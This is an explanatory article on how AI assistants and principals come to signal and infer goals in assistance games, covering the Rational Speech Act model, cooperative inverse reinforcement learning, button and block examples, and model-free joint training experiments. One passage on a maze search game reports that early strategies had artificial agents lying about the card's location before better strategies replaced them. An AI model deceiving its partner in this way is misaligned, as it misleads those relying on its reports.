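# Pragmatic and pedagogical communication in optimised AI agents, with and without explicit user models

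## Speakers, listeners and learning without a model

In pragmatic and pedagogical communication, one party knows a goal, another can help reach it, and each takes account of the other's position. The party who knows the goal chooses actions partly for what they reveal, which researchers call pedagogy. The helper reads those actions as deliberate signals, which is pragmatics. Linguists and psychologists developed these ideas to describe how people talk and teach. The ideas matter for AI because a machine assistant usually starts a job without knowing exactly what its user wants, and because two artificial agents can learn the same habits when their only training signal is a shared score.

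Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work through a small building task in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. The person wants either an L, three blocks tall with a fourth at the side, or another four-block shape that is at most two blocks tall. Two blocks are already stacked when her turn comes. Placing a third on top would rule out the lower shape. She places it at the side instead, which is a sensible step towards either shape.

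A robot that takes this move at face value will reason that someone building the low shape had no other good move, while someone building the L had two and would have made this one half the time. If the robot starts from even odds, it now gives the low shape a probability of two thirds. But it could infer more from the move. If she had wanted the L, she could have made that clear by putting the block on top. She didn't, so she almost certainly wants the low shape.

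The difference can change what the robot builds. If the robot initially gives the low shape a probability of one in four, the face-value reading raises it to two in five. The robot then completes the L, and no move available to the person would have prevented this.

From here on, the *principal* is the player who knows the goal. This is a person when the system is in use, and often another trained agent during training. The *assistant* is the player who has to infer the goal in order to help. A principal is *literal* if she acts only to get the task done, and an assistant is literal if it assumes the principal is. A principal is *pedagogic* if she chooses actions partly for what the assistant will learn from them. An assistant is *pragmatic* if it interprets actions as attempts to inform, though some papers confusingly call such an assistant a "pedagogic robot".

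### From conversation to arithmetic

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, asked how people manage to mean more than they say. In his example, someone asks after a friend who works in a bank and hears that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener works out the unstated suggestion that the friend is dishonest by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful, and then asking why a helpful speaker would mention prison. Grice calls this assumption the cooperative principle, under which speakers should fit their contributions to the purpose of the exchange. It includes maxims about giving enough information and no more, about truth, about relevance and about clarity. Grice thought the same expectations applied outside conversation. For example, someone helping to mend a car should hand over four screws when the job needs four, not two or six.

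The maxims give the direction of an inference but not its size. The Rational Speech Act model (RSA) supplies the size. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), build it from three idealised agents, each reasoning about the one before:

- Literal listener: L0(w | u) ∝ true(u, w) · P(w)
- Speaker: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α · log L0(w | u))
- Pragmatic listener: L1(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) · P(w)

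Here w is what the speaker has in mind, u is the word she utters, P(w) is how likely w was beforehand, true(u, w) is 1 if the word fits w and 0 if not, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The literal listener discards whatever the word rules out. The speaker favours words that would lead that listener to the right answer, and α, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly she favours them. Choosing with probability proportional to the exponential of a coefficient times value is called *Boltzmann-rational* choice, and it is common in this literature.

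Now take two faces and two words. One face wears glasses. The other wears glasses and a hat. The speaker may say only "glasses" or "hat". (Goodman and Frank's own version has a third face with neither, which makes no difference to the sums.)

A literal listener who hears "hat" picks the hatted face with certainty. If he hears "glasses", which fits both faces, he gives each a probability of 1/2. With α set to 1, a speaker who means the hatted face chooses between a word that works every time and one that works half the time, so she says "hat" with probability 2/3 and "glasses" with probability 1/3. A speaker who means the bare-headed face can only say "glasses". A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" therefore weighs 1 against 1/3 and gives the bare-headed face a probability of 3/4. The literal meaning of "glasses" hasn't changed, and the probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4 only because a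 speaker who meant the hatted face would probably have said "hat".

Raising α to 3 strengthens the inference, and the figure rises to 9/10. Prior expectations can push the other way. Suppose the hatted face was three times as likely to come up, but the literal listener inside the calculation still starts from even odds. At α = 1, a pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" then assigns each face a probability of exactly 1/2. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) discusses how these two effects compete. It also adds a cost for each utterance and shows that the speaker's rule then splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which express much of Grice's list algebraically. To capture relevance, the model also needs a topic that the information must bear on.

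The chain could continue, with another speaker reasoning about the pragmatic listener and another listener reasoning about that speaker. The 3/4 would then rise to 5/6 and 7/8, approaching a perfect code. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats this repeated reasoning as one optimisation problem. In its framework, RSA, models of teaching and models of value alignment (getting a machine to pursue what people value) differ mainly in how many rounds they run and how greedily each side chooses.

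People seem to use only shallow recursion when they reason about each other. Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which participants spread a 100-dollar bet over the possible meanings of a word, and RSA fitted the bets closely. In games that need deeper recursion, participants tended to do no better than chance, though later work in a more complex set-up found that perhaps 15% reasoned more deeply. Real speakers also give more detail than they need to ("glasses and no hat"), so RSA describes what listeners assume about speakers better than it describes what speakers do.

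The block scene has the same structure as the game with faces, except that block placements have no dictionary meanings. A block on top works like the word "hat", which fits only one goal, and a block at the side works like "glasses". *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) grounds the meaning of an action in its ordinary purpose. A literal observer asks which goal would make the action sensible. The face-value robot reached 2/3 rather than 1/2 because its calculation already accounted for a person choosing what to do, though not for a person choosing with an audience in mind.

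People adapt their actions to an audience when they have a reason to. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had 59 online participants move through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. Those showing took the route that better signalled the goal in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

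However, an informative act isn't always the most useful one. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the speaker a different aim, to raise the listener's reward. In its example, the listener is picking mushrooms. If he has a single choice to make under supervision, it is best to tell him which mushroom to pick, but if he will forage alone for a long time, a description of what makes a mushroom good helps him more. Information is useful here only insofar as it improves what the listener does next, and the same is true in the game that AI researchers use to study helpers.

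### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a two-player game in which both players share a reward that depends on a goal only the principal knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's reward from their behaviour. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that "cooperative" refers to the human's incentive to behave informatively so that the robot becomes more helpful.

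The game has these ingredients:

- a set of states S
- a set of actions for each player, A^H for the human and A^R for the robot
- a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) for how the actions change the state
- a set Θ of possible goals, and a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)
- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less

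The game starts with a randomly drawn state and goal θ, and only the principal sees θ. At every step both players act and receive the same reward, and the state updates. In the original definition they act at the same time, but in the block task the assistant sees the principal's move before making its own. Together they try to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets such a game in the block-building video game Minecraft. The state consists of an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of cells and the players' positions and inventories. The goal is to build a particular house, one of more than 10^400 possible, which the human can see but the assistant can't. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. In one scene, the assistant has built the walls too tall. The human breaks a single block, and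 the assistant removes the other extra blocks.

What does an assistant have to carry from one step to the next? Besides the current state, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, one thing is enough for optimal play: its *belief*, meaning a probability for every goal in Θ. After seeing the principal take action a^H, the assistant updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ π^H(a^H | s, θ) · b(θ)

The term π^H is the principal's policy, her rule for choosing actions. In general, the policy may also depend on the assistant's current belief. A literal assistant and a pragmatic one both see her place the same block and apply the same rule of probability, but they differ in the policy they assume she follows, and only in that.

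A player's *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is held fixed. An assistant that runs inverse reinforcement learning is giving the best response to a literal principal, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, the two do not make the best possible pair. Both players are rewarded only for the finished house, not for teaching or learning, so signalling is useful only if it increases that reward.

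### Learning with and without a model

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to get higher rewards in future. The methods fall into two groups, depending on whether the agent also has a model that predicts the results of its actions.

*Model-free* methods improve the policy directly from experienced reward, without predicting the next state of the world or the partner's next move. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) uses a version of Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward that will follow from each available action. The training algorithm compares the estimate for the action taken with the reward received plus the highest estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.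 Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Laidlaw and colleagues test, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and is also model-free.

*Model-based* methods plan by trying out actions in a predictor, which is either given or learned. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches a tree of possible continuations before each move. Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero extends that search to assistance games. Its network has extra outputs that predict rewards and the human's next actions, so the search can include what the user might do.

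For an assistant, what happens next depends heavily on the user. Laidlaw and colleagues use an earlier result that when the policy of the principal (the user) is fixed, the game becomes a one-player problem with a hidden goal, and the principal is part of the assistant's environment. So a model that predicts the environment well enough to plan with must also predict the user, while a model-free assistant plans with neither kind of prediction.

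### Three places for a model of the user

A model-free assistant can still involve a model of the user. "Model-free" usually means only that the assistant's algorithm contains no such model, but there can be one in the partner it trains with or in what its network has learned.

An *explicit user model*, from here on, is a component built into the algorithm that predicts what the user will do given a goal. It is either stated or separately trained, and the assistant or its designer can inspect and replace it. The pragmatic robot in the block task has one. It computes how a pedagogic person would choose and feeds the result into Bayes' rule. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) adds one to a program synthesiser, a tool that writes a small program from examples the user supplies. The synthesiser scores each candidate program by how likely an informative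 user would have been to pick those examples for it. This scoring was derived from the RSA equations without any data from users. AssistanceZero's predictor of human actions is also an explicit user model, although it is learned through training.

Deep reinforcement learning takes far more episodes than most people would sit through, so the assistant trains with a substitute for the person. That substitute is a model of the user, even if it isn't called one. Woodward and colleagues use a second network that learns alongside the assistant, then replace it with a human after training. Laidlaw and colleagues train their PPO assistant with a fixed model of a human player, made by imitation learning. Although PPO is model-free and doesn't itself include a user model, here it trains the assistant to respond as well as possible to an explicit model of a person. If that model misrepresents people,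 the assistant adapts to the error.

Research on language has the same division. RSA defines the speaker's behaviour in terms of the listener's probability of picking the right object. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021) points out that other work uses this probability as a training objective, and trains the speaker either together with the listener or against a fixed one. When the listener is fixed, it is the user model, and the trained speaker need not contain any component that represents it.

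Finally, training can leave a policy with an *implicit partner model*, which is information about a partner held in the policy's weights or memory without a component designed for it. In Woodward and colleagues' experiments, two agents collect objects of two kinds on a small grid, and only the principal knows which kind earns points. The assistant's network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from step to step. In the basic task, an assistant with memory contributed 1.3 to the joint reward on average, and one without memory contributed nothing. When the principal was penalised for moving, the figures were 3.2 and 1.3. Both agents could see the whole grid, so the memory most likely held evidence about the goal from the principal's earlier moves. The scores alone don't show how detailed the implicit model is. A network that could predict the principal's next move would do well at this task,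 but so might one that had only learned to link the principal's first few steps to the right kind of object.

The location of the user model matters most when a real user behaves differently from the assumed one. A designer can replace a user model that is a component of the algorithm, but replacing one that served as a training partner means training the agent again. If the assumption about the user is somewhere in the weights, the designer has to find it before addressing it.

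## Why the best joint strategy is to act informatively

Neither player in an assistance game receives reward for explaining the goal or working it out. Yet the highest-scoring pair of strategies often has the principal signal the goal and the assistant interpret her signals. A game with two buttons shows why.

### Two buttons

The game comes from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. The principal wants a red object or a blue one, with equal probability. She presses one of two buttons, and the assistant sees which one and fetches an object. Both players earn 1 if it is the object she wants and 0 otherwise. The original buttons are red and blue, but plain left and right buttons are better here because they don't suggest a meaning.

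A deterministic strategy for the principal names a button for each goal, so she has four. The assistant's strategy names an object for each button, so it has four as well. These are the average rewards for the sixteen pairs:

| Principal's strategy | Left means red, right means blue | Left means blue, right means red | Always fetch red | Always fetch blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left for red, right for blue | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
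| Right for red, left for blue | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two pairs earn 1, two earn 0 and twelve earn 0.5. In the pairs that earn 1, the principal uses a different button for each goal and the assistant interprets the buttons as she intends. In the pairs that earn 0, she does the same, but the assistant interprets each button as the opposite goal. In the other twelve, either the button doesn't depend on the goal or the object doesn't depend on the button, so the assistant does no better than guessing. Both of the highest-scoring pairs communicate, even though the scoring includes no separate reward for communication.

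A literal assistant gets nowhere in this game. A button achieves nothing by itself, so a principal who ignored the assistant would have no reason to prefer either one, and an assistant that assumed this would learn nothing from her choice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive a general limit of this kind. Suppose the assistant gives some goal a probability of b, and that the principal has k equally good moves under that goal. Under the only other possible goal she has m good moves, and these include all k of the first set. When she makes one of the shared moves, an assistant that assumes a perfectly rational literal principal raises the probability of the first goal to

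m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b))

In the block-building task, k is 1 and m is 2, which raises the probability from one half to the two thirds that the face-value robot reached. With the buttons, k and m are both 2, so the probability stays at b. Assuming a more rational principal can't help, because the formula already assumes a perfectly rational one.

### Paying to press

Signals usually have a downside, such as lost time or a step in the wrong direction. To model this, we can remove one button and subtract c from the players' payoff each time the principal presses the other. She can now press or stay silent.

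Suppose she presses only when she wants red, and the assistant fetches red after a press and blue after silence. The assistant then always fetches the right object. She presses half the time, and each press subtracts c from their reward, so their average reward is 1 − c/2. Without signals it is 0.5, so signalling gives a higher average reward whenever c is below 1.

The assistant now learns as much when the principal does nothing as when she presses. She would press if she wanted red, so when she doesn't, the assistant infers that she wants blue. If she pressed for both goals, she would press more often and the assistant could not infer which goal she had.

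Now suppose the principal wants red with probability q, which is less than one half. If she presses only when she wants red, the pair earns 1 − cq on average. If she never presses and the assistant always fetches blue, the pair earns 1 − q. Signalling therefore adds q(1 − c), so it still helps only when c is below 1. In that case, the best strategy is to press for the rarer goal and let the assistant assume the common one otherwise. With q at 0.1 and c at 0.5, pressing for the rare goal earns 0.95, never pressing earns 0.9, and pressing for the common goal earns only 0.55.

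The same use of silence appears in a larger game that Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved exactly in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a robot are making either a sandwich or tomato soup, and on each turn each of them adds an ingredient or waits. The robot doesn't know which dish the person wants. In the optimal solution, it starts with meat, which both dishes need. The person adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. She would never waste a turn this way if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from her waiting that she doesn't want soup. Adding bread instead could mislead the robot, because the soup needs bread too.

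### One planner in place of two

Listing strategy pairs works for the button example, but it doesn't explain why information is valuable in general. The explanation comes from how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the two-player game to a problem with one decision-maker.

A hypothetical coordinator sees everything both players can see, but not the goal. At each step it gives the assistant an action and the principal a rule that lists what to do under every possible goal. The principal applies the rule to her actual goal. The coordinator watches what she does, updates its probability for each goal and issues the next instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every pair of strategies in the original game, the coordinator has a plan that earns the same total reward. Finding the best pair is therefore the same problem as finding the coordinator's best plan.

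That problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which one agent has to plan without seeing the whole state. The hidden state consists of the state of the world and the goal, so there are |S| · |Θ| possibilities. The planner only needs to track the current state and a belief about the goal, because the principal's goal is the only secret in an assistance game. In a general team problem, where each player sees things the others don't, a planner has to track everything each player might have observed so far.

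It is now easy to see what information is worth. In the two-button game, let b be the probability that the principal wants red. If the assistant has to fetch something at once, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max(b, 1 − b)

At even odds, V is 0.5. If the coordinator tells the principal to press left for red and right for blue, her press moves b to 1 or 0, and V is 1 in both cases. The coordinator chooses this rule because it leads to more reward.

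The argument extends to any assistance game. For a fixed plan, expected reward is a weighted average over the possible goals, so it changes along a straight line as the belief changes. V takes the best plan at each belief, and the maximum of several straight lines curves upwards. Now suppose a signal moves the belief from b to one of several new beliefs bᵢ, with probabilities pᵢ. Bayes' rule guarantees that the new beliefs average out to the old one, and the upward curve then gives

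Σ pᵢ V(bᵢ) ≥ V(b)

Information therefore never lowers the average value of the rest of the game, and it raises that value unless a single plan is best whatever the signal is. The principal should accept a worse immediate result whenever the expected rise in V exceeds what she gives up. In the one-button game with unequal odds, V rises from 1 − q to 1 and the expected loss from pressing is cq, so the net gain is again q(1 − c).

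All of this assumes the assistant knows which rule the principal is following. The coordinator ensures this by issuing both halves of the plan, but real players have no coordinator.

### When an expert demonstration teaches badly

Robots often learn from demonstrations, and the usual method assumes that the demonstrator is a literal expert. An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, about making office supplies, shows why a literal expert isn't the best teacher, even for a robot that assumes it is learning from one.

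The principal first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The principal knows θ, but the robot knows only that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

A literal expert makes two of whatever she prefers, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that sees two staples does best by making 90 more. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the principal makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. By giving up 0.02 in the demonstration, she gains about 4.1 overall.

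By the same calculation, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), which is less than the 51 from making one of each when θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, making two paperclips is worse when θ is below 51/92. So the principal should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's best responses stay the same when she does this, so the new pair of strategies is stable. The principal would do better to change her strategy in the literal pair, so that pair is not stable.

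Averaged over all values of θ, the improvement is small: the literal pair earns 69 and the teaching pair about 69.3. Most principals have a clear preference, which an ordinary demonstration already conveys. Teaching makes a real difference only to those who are close to indifferent, because without it the robot would make 90 of one thing when they wanted a mixture.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a navigation task, in which a simulated principal steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then restarted from a random position and had to collect reward on its own. The reward at each position was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, with the weights available only to the principal. The robot estimated the weights with a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes demonstrators do well but imperfectly.

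In one condition the principal simply maximised reward along her route. In the illustrated case she went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. In the other condition she chose her route τ to maximise

φ(τ)·θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the route, where φ(τ) counts the features she passes. The second penalises a route whose counts differ from φ_θ, the counts the robot would expect from someone with her goal. η sets the balance between the two. In the same illustration, this principal visited both high-reward areas.

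The experiment used 500 random sets of weights and gave each set to both kinds of principal. The instructive routes did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its mistaken estimate, and two measures of how wrong the estimate was. The F statistic, which compares the difference between conditions with the noise, was above 962 for each measure, so the advantage was very consistent, though not necessarily large. The robot was literal in both conditions, so the whole improvement came from the principal. However, she knew exactly how the robot would interpret her, which a person using a robot generally won't know.

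A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the principal to be. She did best when it expected behaviour somewhere between random and optimal. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from her route, while one that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same route for many different goals, so she can't show it which goal is hers.

### Grice's maxims in a search task

If shared reward leads agents to inform each other, it should also lead them to follow some of Grice's rules for conversation. Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory*, looked for these rules in a game in which two artificial agents search a maze of 231 squares for the ace of spades. An agent sees the card only when standing on its square, and the agents win when both are there. Private information arises during play, when one agent finds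 the card before the other.

Exact planning is infeasible because each agent can observe things the other can't, so Vogel and colleagues simplified the problem by grouping the squares into 16 regions. They built two kinds of agent. ListenerBot understands messages but sends none and doesn't consider its partner's beliefs. DialogBot estimates what its partner believes, assuming the partner is a ListenerBot, and can say that the card is at the top, bottom, left, right or middle of the board. The agents receive a large reward when both reach the card and a small penalty for every other step. The reward doesn't depend on what either agent believes.

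Over 500 random starting positions, two ListenerBots both reached the card within 50 moves 84.4% of the time, taking 19.8 moves on average. A ListenerBot paired with a DialogBot succeeded 87.2% of the time and averaged 17.5 moves, while two DialogBots succeeded 90.6% of the time and averaged 16.6. The benefit of using DialogBots was moderate, perhaps because two agents searching separately will usually both find the card eventually.

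The DialogBots reported the card's position only after finding it, as Grice's maxim of quality requires, although they had no rule requiring them to be truthful. In some of the poorer strategies that the planning algorithm produced earlier, the agents did lie about the card. Lies confused the partner and lowered the reward, so better strategies replaced these. Strategies in which an agent found the card but didn't mention it also lowered the reward and were replaced. When the card was in the lower left corner, DialogBot alternated between "left" and "bottom" because it had no word for the corner. Vogel and colleagues count this as being relevant and giving enough information. The vocabulary was too small to test whether the agents would also be brief and clear.

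The meanings of the words in this experiment came from records of people playing a similar game, and the estimate of the partner's beliefs was part of DialogBot's design, so neither emerged from reward. The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that an agent with a language and a model of its listener doesn't also need rules of good conversation.

Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky (2013), in *Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs*, derive implied meanings in the same way. Their agents play a game much like the earlier one with hats and glasses, and both earn a reward if the listener picks the right face. This reward is enough for a listener that models the speaker's planning to interpret "glasses" as the face with glasses but no hat.

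### When informing stops paying

Signalling in the button game requires four conditions. First, the players must share a reward. If the assistant earned 1 for every red object, it would fetch red whatever the principal pressed, and she would have no reason to choose her button with care. Second, the principal must know something the assistant doesn't. If the assistant can already see the goal, a press gives it no new information.

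The assistant must be able to use what it learns. If the blue object is out of reach, the same action is best after either button, and V doesn't rise. This also limits how much is worth saying. Khani, Goodman and Liang (2018), in *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games*, study pairs of people who have to find an object when one sees only letters and the other only digits. The reward depends on private information, so the players have to share that information, but only the part that affects the reward. In the office supplies example, the principal conveys which of the robot's three actions she wants, not θ itself, and the robot can't use more detail than that.

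Finally, acting informatively has to gain more reward than it gives up. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) places this trade-off at the centre of the problem, because the same action both earns reward and carries a message. The buttons are a special case in which earning reward and sending a message are separate. In most tasks the principal can signal only through her ordinary actions, and the most informative one may set the work back.

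### What an optimum leaves open

Even when all four conditions hold, there may be more than one best pair of strategies. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) calls a pair that coordinates perfectly a "signaling system", and a game with two states and two messages has exactly two. With n goals and n free signals there are n! perfect codes, which is more than 3.6 million when n is 10. Costs sometimes make one code better than the others, as in the one-button game with unequal odds. Otherwise all the perfect codes earn the same reward, and two players who learned different ones can fail completely when they meet, as the zeros in the table show.

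Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that their optimal pair is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the principal sees her goal. A person meeting an assistant for the first time has had no chance to coordinate with it. People also may not find an optimal code natural. Khani and colleagues could in principle have solved their game for the best strategy, but they expected the result to be far from human communication, so they modelled how people play instead.

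The best pair can also be very hard to find. In a one-round game with N goals, M_H actions for the principal and M_A for the assistant, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count M_H^N · M_A^(M_H) pairs of strategies. Two goals, two buttons and two objects give the sixteen pairs in the table, and ten of each give 10^20. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward unless RP = NP. That would mean fast randomised algorithms could solve many problems that researchers believe to be hard. The limit applies to the worst case, and particular games can be much easier.

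The problem is still hard with a coordinator, which has to choose a rule covering every goal from |A^H|^|Θ| possible rules at each step. When Malik and colleagues applied the standard exact method to a cooking game with two ingredients, it took 4.4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. Their own method avoids this exponential growth by computing the principal's best action directly.

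Learning may not reach the best pair either. Of the twelve mediocre pairs in the table, four are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In these four, the principal always presses the same button and the assistant always fetches the same object. Varying the button wouldn't help the principal because the assistant ignores it, and the assistant can't learn anything from a button press that is always the same. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) finds the same result in its own game, where never signalling and never responding is always an equilibrium.

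When pressing a button carries no penalty, either player can drift away from the deadlock without losing anything, and a code may then form by accident. A penalty for pressing makes the deadlock harder to leave. In the one-button game with unequal odds, suppose the principal never presses and the assistant fetches the common object whether or not she presses. If she tries a press, she loses c and gains nothing. As long as the assistant regards a stray press as meaningless, fetching the common object remains its best choice too. Each player now strictly prefers to carry on, although both would do better with a code.

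Such strict equilibria attract learning algorithms. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ran four common methods, including PPO, on small signalling games in which the sender and receiver may have different rewards. The methods reliably converged when a game's only equilibrium was strict, whether each type of sender had its own signal or all types sent the same one and conveyed nothing. Sahitaj and colleagues also prove that some of these methods converge to strict informative equilibria if they start close enough, but this gives little assurance for a pair whose signals convey almost nothing at the start.

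An assistant can fail to learn even when its partner's behaviour is fixed and informative. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a PPO assistant beside a simulated builder, and each block the builder placed was evidence about the house. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

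## Communication that appears in model-free joint training

Two agents can learn to communicate from shared reward alone, at least in small tasks. The fullest evidence is still a 2019 object-collecting study by Woodward and colleagues, which uses simple tasks but has all the parts of an assistance game. The assistant has no explicit model of the principal, and the agents can communicate only by moving. Woodward and colleagues also tested the trained assistants with people.

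### The training loop

The agents face a new task in every episode. In the basic version, ten objects of two kinds lie on a 5-by-5 grid, and one kind is the target. Only the principal's input includes the target. For ten steps both agents move at once, each going one square in any direction or staying put. When either agent collects an object, both gain 1 point if it is the target kind and lose 1 if it isn't. The assistant doesn't see the score during the episode, so it has to identify the target by watching the principal rather than by picking something up and checking.

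After each batch of 100 episodes, the training program updates both networks by deep recurrent Q-learning. Each update moves a network's estimate of future reward, Q(o, a, h), towards

r + γ · max Q(o′, a′, h′)

where o is the agent's current view, a is its action, h is its memory of the episode so far, r is the reward just received, and the primes mark the next step. Both agents act at random 5% of the time, so that they keep trying new things. The two networks share no weights and learn from separate updates, as Woodward and colleagues explain on the project's web page. In most of the experiments the agents went through 150,000 updates, or 15 million episodes.

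The assistant needs a memory to store what it learns about the current target, because its weights stay fixed during an episode and the target changes between episodes. The program wipes this memory before the next episode. When Woodward and colleagues removed the memory, the assistant in the basic task moved on 80% of steps but never collected an object. Avoiding objects made sense because an object of unknown value is as likely to lose a point as to earn one.

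Woodward and colleagues left out a message channel because people find it hard to interpret the symbols that networks invent. They hoped that signals made of ordinary movement would also work with human users. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) had already seen agents point and guide each other when they had no language. However, their method needed a differentiable environment, in which the algorithm can calculate how a slight change in an action would change the outcome, whereas Q-learning needs only observations, actions and rewards. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) also confines communication to ordinary actions, but its agents have explicit models of each other's beliefs, so it doesn't show what agents can learn without such models.

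### Standing still

Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents and tested them on 100 new tasks. In one version, movement was free. In another, the pair lost 0.4 points whenever the principal moved, which gave her a reason to leave the work to the assistant. These are the average joint rewards:

| Who plays | Movement is free | Principal's moves lose 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
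| Principal and assistant without memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Principal and assistant with memory | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Principal and assistant that sees the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When there was no penalty for movement, the trained assistant provided about two thirds of the benefit of an assistant that could see the target. With the penalty, it provided about 86% and earned most of the pair's points itself. In one of the illustrated episodes with the penalty, the assistant inferred the target from the principal's stillness, which works like silence in the one-button game.

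This is easier to follow in the simpler task of a companion paper. *Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) puts the two agents on a line of five squares. Objects appear alternately at the two ends, 20 in each episode, and on average half of them are worth collecting. The principal loses 0.1 points for each move. Alone, she made 29.48 moves per episode and earned 5.99 points. With a trained assistant, she made 3.98 moves and the pair earned 9.29 points, out of a possible 10 or so. Of this 3.3-point improvement, about 2.55 points came from lower movement penalties and about 0.75 from objects.

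In the learned strategy, the principal collects the first object if it is good and stays still if it is bad. Either action shows the assistant which kind to collect, and the assistant then does nearly all the collecting. The principal will even leave an adjacent good object and wait for the assistant to cross the grid to get it.

The pair learned this in three phases. The principal first learned to collect good objects herself, then the assistant learned to join in, and finally the principal handed the work over. This order helps explain how the pair avoided the deadlock seen in the two-button game, where the principal has no reason to vary her button until the assistant responds to it. Here she had a reason to collect good objects before the assistant could interpret her moves, so her moves carried information from early in training and the assistant could learn to use it.

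The pair didn't quite reach the best joint strategy. When the first object is good, the principal only needs to take one step towards it and can leave the rest to the assistant, but the trained principal collected the object itself.

### Following and asking

In another experiment, Woodward and colleagues limited each agent's view to the squares around it and placed objects only at the edge of the grid. The assistant had to stay near the principal to learn anything. It walked with her until she did something that revealed the target, then went to collect objects by itself. The pair earned 4.7 points, 1.9 of them from the assistant. Woodward and colleagues give no baseline for this version, so the score doesn't show how much following the principal helped.

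Both agents also tended to move in the same direction on the first step, though that direction differed between training runs. This is a convention, since any direction works as long as both agents choose it. It causes problems with a new partner, because if an assistant always starts by going left and a person starts by going right, they immediately lose sight of each other. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with a population of partners to reduce such habits.

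Another experiment produced something like a question and an answer. The agents were in a small L-shaped corridor with one object and could see only one square away. In half of the tasks the assistant could tell whether the object was worth collecting, but the principal didn't know which tasks these were. Each of her moves lost 0.1 points, so informing the assistant every time would have wasted points.

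When the assistant lacked the information, it learned to step into the principal's view. She then moved until she could see the object. If it was good, she took one more step towards it, and if it was bad, she stayed put. The assistant collected the object or left it accordingly. On average the assistant earned 0.5 points and the principal lost 0.1. If half of the objects were good, 0.5 is the most the assistant could have earned, so the exchange worked almost perfectly. But the agents trained on all eight possible tasks, so this experiment doesn't show that they could ask questions in a new situation.

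The exchange also depended on timing. Late in one illustrated episode, the assistant wandered into the principal's view when it already knew that the object was bad, and she didn't respond. The principal seems to have treated stepping into view as a question only at the usual moment, and a human partner would have no way of knowing when that was. Woodward and colleagues think that starting the agents at different random steps might prevent this.

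### Ten people and ten assistants

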